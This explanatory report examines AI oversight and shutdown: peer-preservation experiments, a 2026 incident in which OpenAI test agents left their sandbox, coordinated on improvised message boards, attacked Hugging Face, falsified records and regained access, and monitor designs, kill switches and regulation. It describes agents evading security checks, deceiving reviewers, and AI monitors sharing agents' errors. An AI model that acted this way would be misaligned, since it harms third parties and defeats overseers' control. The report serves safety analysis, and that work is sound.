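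A last difficulty is that the evidence is aging. Developers have since released newer models than those Potter and colleagues tested, and Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour changed under the same name. The replication's newest model, Kimi K3, still protected peers. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the trends that might help predict their behaviour are inconsistent. Larger Qwen models did better, but in the reasoning tests the direction of the trend depended on the developer. Anthropic's conflicting-orders test covers newer models, but it measured how agents treat rivals and did not ask them to carry out a legitimate shutdown.

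### A person in the same seat

To conclude that an AI is worse than a person at shutting down another AI, researchers would have to put people through the same tests, and no published study appears to have done so. *Peer preservation in LLMs* replaced the AI being graded with a human employee, but a model still did the grading. A follow-up by Potter and colleagues made models choose between a peer AI and a human partner, so it also tests models, not people.

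The closest human comparison concerns obedience to bad orders. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development with more than 8,000 participants. AI systems followed unethical instructions more often than people did, and people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to an AI. People are therefore not always the more obedient overseers, and their disobedience can be an advantage if the order to shut an agent down is improper, for instance because the agent has reported a fraud. The peer-preservation tests don't measure this advantage, because they count every refusal to go along with the shutdown as a failure.

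A person given an ordinary, legitimate order would probably comply far more often than Gemini 3 Flash did, because most people have no reason to rescue a program that failed its benchmark. But some overseers have a stake in the agent, such as the engineer who built it or the team whose deadline depends on it, and they might also grade it generously. People might be most lenient when a low grade would lead to a human colleague losing their job. In that situation, the replication found that models protected the human about as much as they protected AIs.

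A person is more likely to pass a failing agent by accident than to protect it, and these tests would not detect that carelessness. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands, presumably without any attachment to the agent that proposed them. To separate carelessness from protection, an experiment could give people and models the same 20 answers and pass mark, and vary only whether a low score retires an AI, gets a person fired or has no consequence.

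## Records from deployed systems and incidents

The shutdown experiments placed models in invented companies with invented peers. Records of real systems avoid that problem, but they weren't collected to answer a particular question, and they omit anything their keepers missed. The most detailed record so far covers an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents spent several days on activity that someone should have stopped.

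### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 of 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but agents found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and reach the internet through it.

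METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. The real scorer was simpler than they assumed, so the attack gained them nothing.

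People at OpenAI had several chances to step in. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July 5 alarm did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Security software flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
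| July 5 | An alarm followed the crash of the package server | Took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had entered its systems | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Security software flagged unusual use of credentials | Stopped the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

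Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the stop. People noticed the behaviour in May and security software raised three alarms, so detection was not the main problem. On June 27 the responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff still let the run continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, though scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a test of hacking skill.

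On July 5, OpenAI staff rebuilt the package server to close a security hole and unintentionally erased the message board the agents used to communicate. By the end of July 8, agents had set up two new boards by other methods. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents while agents were using an earlier board, so erasing the board did not remove the habit of looking for a place to leave messages.

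No AI overseer monitored these runs. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had also left off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and at least nine days before the alarm that led to a stop. But OpenAI improved those monitors during the investigation, with this incident in mind, so they might still miss a different kind of misbehaviour. Paging someone also helps only if that person acts, and on June 27 people were already looking at the evidence.

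Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it. According to the statement that Perez cites, it used its security team and its own AI agents to do this. The attack had already slowed by then. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was.

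On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered creating a new credential to replace the one that no longer worked. A lockout comes with no explanation, so an agent can easily mistake it for a technical fault. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by giving the agent the reason it refused an action. Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19, when they gained administrator control of one of its computing clusters.

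OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but on July 29 it found another copy still in use. Shutting down agents also does not delete what they stored. On July 19, agents built on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

### What the agents did about one another

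Each of the 1,200 agents could see what the others were doing, so each could have acted as an overseer. A small minority objected. OpenAI describes agents that read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90% soon joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it".

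The agents also created their own ways to intervene, posting HOLD, VETO and STOP messages to keep from damaging one another's work. Sometimes these worked as a person would want. One agent had found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But in another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as permission.

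A message from another agent could also lead an agent to continue after it had stopped itself. One agent had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. When a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants similarly gave way to a manager's note. Some agents began to doubt who was writing. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish keys for signing their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. However, one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

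Agents recruited other agents to try risky experiments on the recruits' own sandboxes for the benefit of the group. They usually recruited agents that were close to running out of budget. In one case, an agent tried a method that could permanently crash its sandbox, at another agent's urging, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. The agents put their shared project ahead of keeping every member running. This behavior is closer to Anthropic's test with contradictory orders, in which copies of one model disabled each other, than to the general reluctance to let another AI stop that peer-preservation experiments might suggest.

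No agent alerted a person. METR used a model to search the transcripts for any agent that had considered doing so, and found between three and six. One reasoned that reporting was not its job. Others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote, and it did not look further. Some reported problems to the message board, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell. OpenAI had given the agents no person to contact, so the result doesn't show whether they would have used a reporting channel if they had one.

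The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. A simpler explanation than greater respect for human oversight is that automated checks kept blocking them, while no person did until the last few days.

### An AI reviewer that took the agents' side

The METR researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI analysts built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to look again, it suggested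 that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

The attacker and the reviewer accepted the same bad authority, which makes this a real-world case of the shared-fault problem described at the start of the comparison. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but that the investigation couldn't have been done in the time available without AI. It found no case of an analyst lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The finding that no agent alerted a person also came from an AI search, so it is more likely to be wrong than a count made by hand.

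Agents had also falsified the record of a command or its output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases METR found were small tests, but an overseer that reads only an agent's actions could be misled by a falsified record. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, where they often wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer. Claude Code's auto mode withholds such reasoning from its classifier, which would have hidden some of the clearest evidence in this incident. Such evidence may become harder to get, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

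### How OpenAI now divides the work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a new arrangement in which AI systems do the watching and people make the decision:

1. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators examine the agent's actions, any reasoning they can see and the whole sequence of events, using more computing power as a concern moves up.
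3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

With the last step, staff need a reason to let the run continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. The new default suits people who are unsure, as the on-call staff probably were.

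OpenAI also aims to send its alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the decision to pause. The agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, and pausing them after an hour would have prevented most of that. A pause after an hour would have been too late for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds, because an action that fast has to be vetoed before it runs.

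The monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of that used by the models it watches, but the alternative of pausing training also delayed OpenAI's work. The company had put two weeks of training on hold while it improved its safeguards.

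A decision to stop also needs a reliable way to take effect. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job from the model it is using. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. The job sends this number with each request to a model, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, someone sends its number to Control Room, which refuses every further request. The model can produce output for at most 35 seconds after the order, because recent permissions are stored to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

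OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because researchers write their own jobs and change them often. An agent that rewrote its own job's code would still need permission for its next output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, including those for harmless work. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe, for every research job that uses agents.

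CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job can keep running after Control Room cuts it off from the model. A program that an agent had already started might therefore finish running. Similarly, in July, agents' stored keys remained after the agents stopped.

Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. According to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model watches each frontier model during training and can give the order. OpenAI says this monitor caught a model in training contacting an outside chatbot in September. The company then paused training of its strongest models until October 1. This success is encouraging after the failures of May and June, but one case is little evidence of how often the monitor misses something.

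In August, monitors raised the alarm and people decided what to do. By November, a monitor could also stop a job, and OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Peer-preservation is relevant here because one model would be ending another's run. Knecht and colleagues' results suggest that interference should be less likely when a stop is routine and deletes nothing, as it is here, but more likely when the model's own task is to trigger the stop, as the monitor's is. There appears to be no published test of monitors in this role.

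OpenAI has not said how often anyone has used Control Room or how many of its alarms were false, as CIOL notes. If most are false, as is likely when harmful events are rare, staff could get used to dismissing them. The 30-minute rule would protect the company only as long as staff properly check the alarms.

### When the user is the overseer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI later restored access with a monitor that watched whole sessions instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and continues if the alarm was false.

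OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one missed case, to use a command-line tool, the model started a second copy of Codex in a mode that skips approvals. Sessions like these had prompted OpenAI to build the monitor, so this was an easy test.

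The user still makes the final decision, which is a weakness if users approve as readily as Anthropic's testers did. A paused session might get more attention than one of many permission prompts in a day, because it happens less often and comes with a specific concern. OpenAI doesn't report how often users resume sessions they should have ended, which would help show whether it does.

Users can also interrupt an agent without being prompted. Experienced users do this more often than new ones, according to the Anthropic data in the Singapore Consensus. They may watch the direction of the work more closely, but they may also give agents harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Interruption rates can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether interrupting helped. Testing whether it helped would require running the same sessions without the interruption, as Vasudev and colleagues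 did with their critic.

### Collections of incidents

Single incidents may not be typical. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for names of agent products, the databases' own "agentic" label, and "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. Two researchers checked these against the original news reports and kept 695 in which an agent had failed a person who was using it or had encountered it. On 50 cases that both judged separately, their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

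Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types. One covers cases in which nobody intervened in time, and another covers failed interventions and handovers between agent and person. They separated the two because the user could have done different things in each. They also recorded whether the user took part in each of the agent's steps or the agent worked alone. All 12 types occurred in both situations, but cases in which the agent worked more independently included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent.

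In one of their examples, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. The rule that two people must approve production changes was sound, but this access let Kiro bypass it, and Kiro took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The collection is incomplete. Its makers checked 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in it, which suggests that it is missing roughly 230, or about a quarter, of the relevant cases in the databases. The databases are also incomplete. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other had 16, with only six in common. If each had drawn independently from the same pool of reported incidents, the pool would contain about 53, of which the two together would have found 30. The real pool is probably larger, because both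 databases rely on news reports and so tend to include the same famous cases.

Harms that an overseer prevented are even less likely to appear in incident records. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That makes sense for a study of failures, but it would also remove any case in which an overseer stopped the agent in time. Counting incidents therefore can't show which kind of overseer works better.

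Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions under AI review and 100 under human review, with the miss rates from Anthropic's August test. The AI would let through about 110 and the people about 86, so the AI would appear in more incident reports despite missing a far smaller share. Companies also don't assign overseers at random. If a company follows Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes, human reviewers will be involved in its worst accidents, however good those reviewers are.

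Perez instead studied whether anyone stopped the harmful system. He had two language models from different developers independently code about 1,400 incidents under rules he had set in advance, and kept 1,213. No one had stopped the system in about 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible, he found that what was missing was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system for harms involving information, money or society at large, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

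The 80% figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues found that news reports rarely describe details such as approval requirements consistently, and a coder can't tell an unreported stop from one that never happened. Using models from two developers guards against the quirks of one model, but both could still misread a vague report in the same way. The difference between kinds of harm seems more reliable than the total, because missing details could produce that difference only if they affected some kinds of harm more than others.

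The OpenAI incident doesn't fit neatly into either group. On June 27, the staff had the technical means and authority to stop the evaluation, but no rule about what evidence should make them do so. The leaders who responded on July 5 didn't know what a team had seen in May. Perez's theory covers both gaps because it treats the evidence that justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts, as separate requirements from authority and technical means.

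On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a demonstration that someone could get around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was broader than the order required. Perez reports that access returned in stages and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Before that, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method used in the demonstration, so blocking by an AI replaced a shutdown that people had imposed.

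## Designs that combine several kinds of intervention

Nobody had planned how people and software would take turns intervening on Fable 5. An organisation that runs its own agents can decide beforehand when software may stop an agent without human approval, when a person must decide, and how a stopped agent resumes work. No published study appears to test such an arrangement in full, so the example below is a proposal based on evidence about its parts.

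### A company with 200 agents

A hypothetical retailer has 200 agents that write code, answer customers and pay suppliers, taking 100,000 actions a day in total. If the proportions match OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, about 92,800 actions would stay inside the sandbox and 7,200 would need a decision. An AI reviewer would refuse about 70 of those. The agents would find a safer way to continue after 40 of these refusals, leaving 30 problems a day for people to handle.

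| What the agent does | Response | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file inside its sandbox | Log it | Nobody |
| Changes something outside the sandbox that the company can change back, such as a product page | Veto it if it looks harmful, and give the agent a reason | One AI reviewer |
| Takes a small step that the company can't take back, such as emailing a customer | Hold it for ten minutes, then release it | Two AI reviewers from different developers, either of which can veto |
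| Takes a large step that the company can't take back, such as paying a new supplier $50,000 | Hold it until someone answers | The person responsible for that system |
| Collects three refusals in a row, or looks for credentials that nobody gave it | Pause the agent and cancel its credentials | Software at once, then a person within 30 minutes |
| Shows the same fault as several other agents, or messages them through a channel nobody set up | Pause every agent built on that model | An AI monitor at once, then the manager on call |
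| Reaches another company's systems | Pause it at once, then shut it down and warn the other company | Software for the pause, the manager on call for the rest |

Decisions move from software to people as mistakes become harder to reverse. A single classifier that misses about one harmful action in ten is good enough for reviewing new product pages, because the retailer can restore the old page if the classifier wrongly approves a new one. Payments need more human review because money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

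An action can be reversed while it is on hold. Perez proposes that the law require a hold for certain actions, for example by keeping a deletion recoverable or a transfer unsettled, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. This may be the easiest improvement to make, because it lowers the accuracy every overseer needs. If the retailer keeps deleted records for 48 hours, it can leave many deletions to the AI reviewer.

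Pauses have to be automatic when an agent can do damage faster than a person can read an alert. They also have to cause little disruption, because many will be mistakes. Pausing one agent for half an hour delays little work. Pausing all 120 agents that share a model delays 120 times as much, so the monitor should need stronger evidence before it does that.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies similar reasoning to the defender's own actions. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, its framework calls for estimating the risk of each defensive step and automating the least risky first. These steps often advise a person without changing the system. The NCSC's Dave Chismon cautions that defenders still need research to prove that "low risk" steps really are low risk. Even pausing an agent can be risky, because stopping halfway through moving a database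 may leave it unusable. The retailer therefore has to define a safe stopping point for each long job.

The table leaves out warnings and requests for revision because they help only when an agent fails often enough that they rescue more runs than they spoil. The retailer could add them after a pilot.

In every row, ordinary software carries out the stop, even when a model decides that something is wrong. This is a precaution against the interference that Knecht and colleagues found, though nobody has tested whether it helps. Perez adds that the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop order applies to it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

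The sixth row needs a monitor that checks the actions of several agents together, because each agent's actions can look harmless on their own. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, describes such a case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. A hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and handed them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the parts as an attack. A reviewer that sees one agent's actions at a time would have the same trouble.

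### Why overseers should miss different things

Using two overseers helps only to the extent that each catches what the other misses. Suppose that they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful actions and that either one can veto. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it, which happens with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

The first term is the chance that both overseers miss if their misses are unrelated. A yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), so the square root is the product of the two overseers' standard deviations. Multiplying it by ρ, the correlation between their misses, gives the extra probability from shared mistakes.

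Anthropic's classifier had an 11% miss rate in August. Two classifiers with that rate would together miss 1.2% if their errors were independent, 6.1% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, and 11% if it were 1. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic tested only one classifier and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for two.

Adding a tired person who misses 86% lowers the classifier's 11% miss rate only to about 9.5%, even if their errors are independent. In the August counts, the errors were not quite independent. With independent errors, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they stopped 6, so the pair missed 10.4%. Presumably, some of the commands that got past the classifier also looked harmless to people.

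A mediocre overseer whose errors differ from the classifier's can reduce missed harmful actions more than a good one whose errors are similar. A person who misses 40% of harmful actions, as Yan's participants did, would cut the joint miss rate to 4.4% if their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. A second classifier that misses only 11%, but whose errors correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.5, would cut it only to 6.1%.

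A second veto also stops more harmless work. If each classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of 7,200 requests a day, one blocks about 29 and two block up to 58. The retailer therefore uses two reviewers only for actions it can't undo.

### Copies of one model

Overseers built on the same model are likely to have a high ρ. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, several agents titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

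The agents made similar mistakes, in addition to choosing the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents betrayed one another at the same time and lowered their own scores.

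These agents had nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more. A reviewer also reads different material from the agent it reviews, which should make their errors less alike. But if both are the same model, they still share any misjudgements that come from training.

Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, and ideally from a different family. Monitors usually are different models, but they come from a different family less often. Something in a shared environment, such as a hidden trigger in a company's code, might make many copies of a model misbehave at once. If the monitor were the same model and read the same code, it could be affected too.

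There is good evidence that using another developer's model helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and that more accurate models also make more similar errors. If the retailer buys the two best reviewers on the market, their errors may therefore overlap more than one would expect from two different companies' models.

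*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. In earlier research, human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3.

If the two classifiers had a ρ of 0.77, they would jointly miss 8.7% of harmful actions, compared with 3.2% if ρ were 0.2. This is only a rough guide, because the measured correlation between reviewers could be much lower than between forecasters. An unlikely event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, and a forecast can be wrong by any amount, whereas a reviewer either catches an action or doesn't.

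The retailer can measure ρ for itself, and the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is a good starting point. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compare this with how often the other models agree on a wrong answer to that question, so that a pair doesn't look alike just because many models give the same wrong answer.

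A company can choose reviewers in a similar way, by giving several candidates the same known harmful actions and picking the pair with the lowest joint miss rate. That pair may not include the best individual reviewer. Estimating a joint miss rate of about 6% to within 3 points takes roughly 240 harmful actions. Few companies have that many real ones, so most would have to add synthetic attacks.

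Fixed rules also add variety. A rule that no agent may delete production data during working hours covers only what it specifies, but persuasive wording has no effect on it, and its errors are largely unrelated to a language model's.

### Training against the overseer

Anderson also warns that adding an AI grader to catch bad behaviour during training can backfire. If an agent earns more reward by taking credit for other agents' work, and the grader penalises the cases it detects, training favours agents that take credit in ways the grader misses. Agents might even learn to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. Anderson thinks this could happen even if developers never train against the monitor directly.

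This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but one of Anderson's examples suggests that removing the reward for a behaviour is a better remedy, because it avoids teaching the model to hide the behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When it trained Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared.

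A company that buys a finished model and vetoes its actions puts much less of this pressure on it, because a veto doesn't change the model's weights. Some pressure remains, because if the retailer drops the agent set-ups that trigger the most alarms, it may keep the ones that are best at avoiding alarms. Anderson makes a similar point about groups of agents, arguing that those that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

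One precaution is to keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never influence training or the choice of agents. If the ordinary reviewer raises fewer alarms over time but the separate monitor doesn't, the agents have probably become better at hiding problems.

### Choosing what to send to a person

Turan penalizes an AI guard 1 point for interrupting a person unnecessarily, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. If the reviewer never errs, the guard should ask whenever an action has more than a 2% chance of being one that should be blocked, because 2% of 50 is 1. On Turan's 125 difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost all of them.

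Human reviewers miss some harmful actions, which raises the threshold for asking them. If a reviewer catches a share r of harmful actions, asking reduces the expected loss from each one by only 50r, so the guard should ask when the chance of harm is above 1/(50r). That is 4% for a reviewer who catches half, and about 14% for one who catches 14%, as Anthropic's testers did. This calculation extends Turan's costs but leaves out reviewer fatigue, so it still understates the case for asking less often.

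In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who tires after 10 requests let 69% of dangerous actions through when sent everything, and 56% when sent only the best-chosen share. For a reviewer who tires after 50 requests, the figures were 39% and 22%. Choosing well therefore cut the share of dangerous actions let through by 13 to 17 points, while five times the capacity cut it by 30 to 34. If people tire roughly as the simulation assumes, a company should add reviewers before it fine-tunes the threshold for sending them requests.

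The retailer's workload is manageable. Adding 20 large, irreversible actions a day to the 30 unresolved refusals gives each of five reviewers 10 requests. The best requests to send depend on what the customer or the company wants, and each should be worded to make its consequence plain, such as "pay $50,000 to a supplier we have never used".

Sending a person the cases where two AI reviewers disagree can let more harmful actions through if the person can overrule a veto. For example, if two classifiers each miss 11% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 6.1% of harmful actions and exactly one catches another 9.8%. If a tired person approves 86% of the disputed harmful actions, 14.5% get through in total, compared with 11% for one classifier alone. The person has to catch more than half of the disputed harmful actions for the arrangement to beat one classifier.

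The retailer therefore needs to know how well its reviewers are doing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Three planted requests a day would give about 60 a month, enough to show whether the team catches nearly all of them or only half. The harness must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend matching reviewers to work they understand and dropping output targets, since people paid to clear requests quickly will rush their approvals.

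Even alert reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as the cautious one. Human reviewers may differ more or less than this, but if a company doesn't write down its limits, what it allows will depend on who is reviewing.

### Restarting an agent

Restarting an agent before anyone knows what went wrong can undo the benefit of stopping it, as happened when OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July. The retailer should therefore find the cause before restarting the agent.

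An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of stopping a payment agent. This may not cancel an instruction the agent has already sent, so staff first have to check outside the agent whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped. They also need to correct any records the agent changed and look for scheduled jobs. A dashboard that shows no activity can make the problem seem over while other services are still processing the agent's instructions.

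The agent then needs new credentials, and the company has to delete any notes or keys the old session left where other agents could find them. The company also has to change something about the job, perhaps by using a clearer instruction, a narrower permission or a different model. Otherwise, a fresh copy of the same model with the same task and files will probably make the same choice, for the same reason that 18 agents chose the same branch name.

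Before the restart, the retailer can replay the incident to its reviewers. If none of them catches the problem, they will miss it again. The agent can then return with read-only access, and regain permission to write and make payments after it has run for a while without trouble.

Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who can stop an agent and who can approve a restart. These should be different roles. Any employee should be able to pause an agent, because a mistaken pause does little harm. The person who approves the restart should not be someone whose deadline depends on it.

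### Who may order a stop

Governments have begun to address how AI systems are stopped, but few have set binding rules. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven have binding requirements about stopping a system. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it runs.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to let human overseers halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state and that no public authority can press the button. A company that uses such a system must suspend it and tell the maker and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed.

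These duties are not yet in force. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU delayed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. They also explain that an agent isn't high-risk just because it is an agent. Much depends on whether its use appears on a list that includes education and the courts. The duty would cover an agent that decided school admissions, but probably not the retailer's payment agent. Where the duty applies, the Act calls for a human who can intervene, so an AI reviewer could support that person but not replace them. Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach suits agents poorly, because companies buy agents to work largely without people.

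A separate EU power could affect the retailer more abruptly. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The retailer could then lose the model behind most of its agents even if it had done nothing wrong.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, was with the House Homeland Security Committee and that its sponsor wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems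 that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The bill's reporting deadline is also slow, since developers would have 15 days to report an incident and the agents needed less than a day to carry out their attack.

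Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law in time. He also fears that companies would do only the minimum the law requires. His point about timing is a good objection to the government's power to order a stop, but a weaker one to the duty to keep a working switch, because a company could use the switch itself long before any official ordered it to.

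California has no shutdown requirement yet either. The September 2026 executive order asked officials and outside experts for recommendations. It did not require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Governor Gavin Newsom published the recommendations on November 18. They include verified shutdown procedures and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

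CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use the kill switch when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, so the proposal is a change of position.

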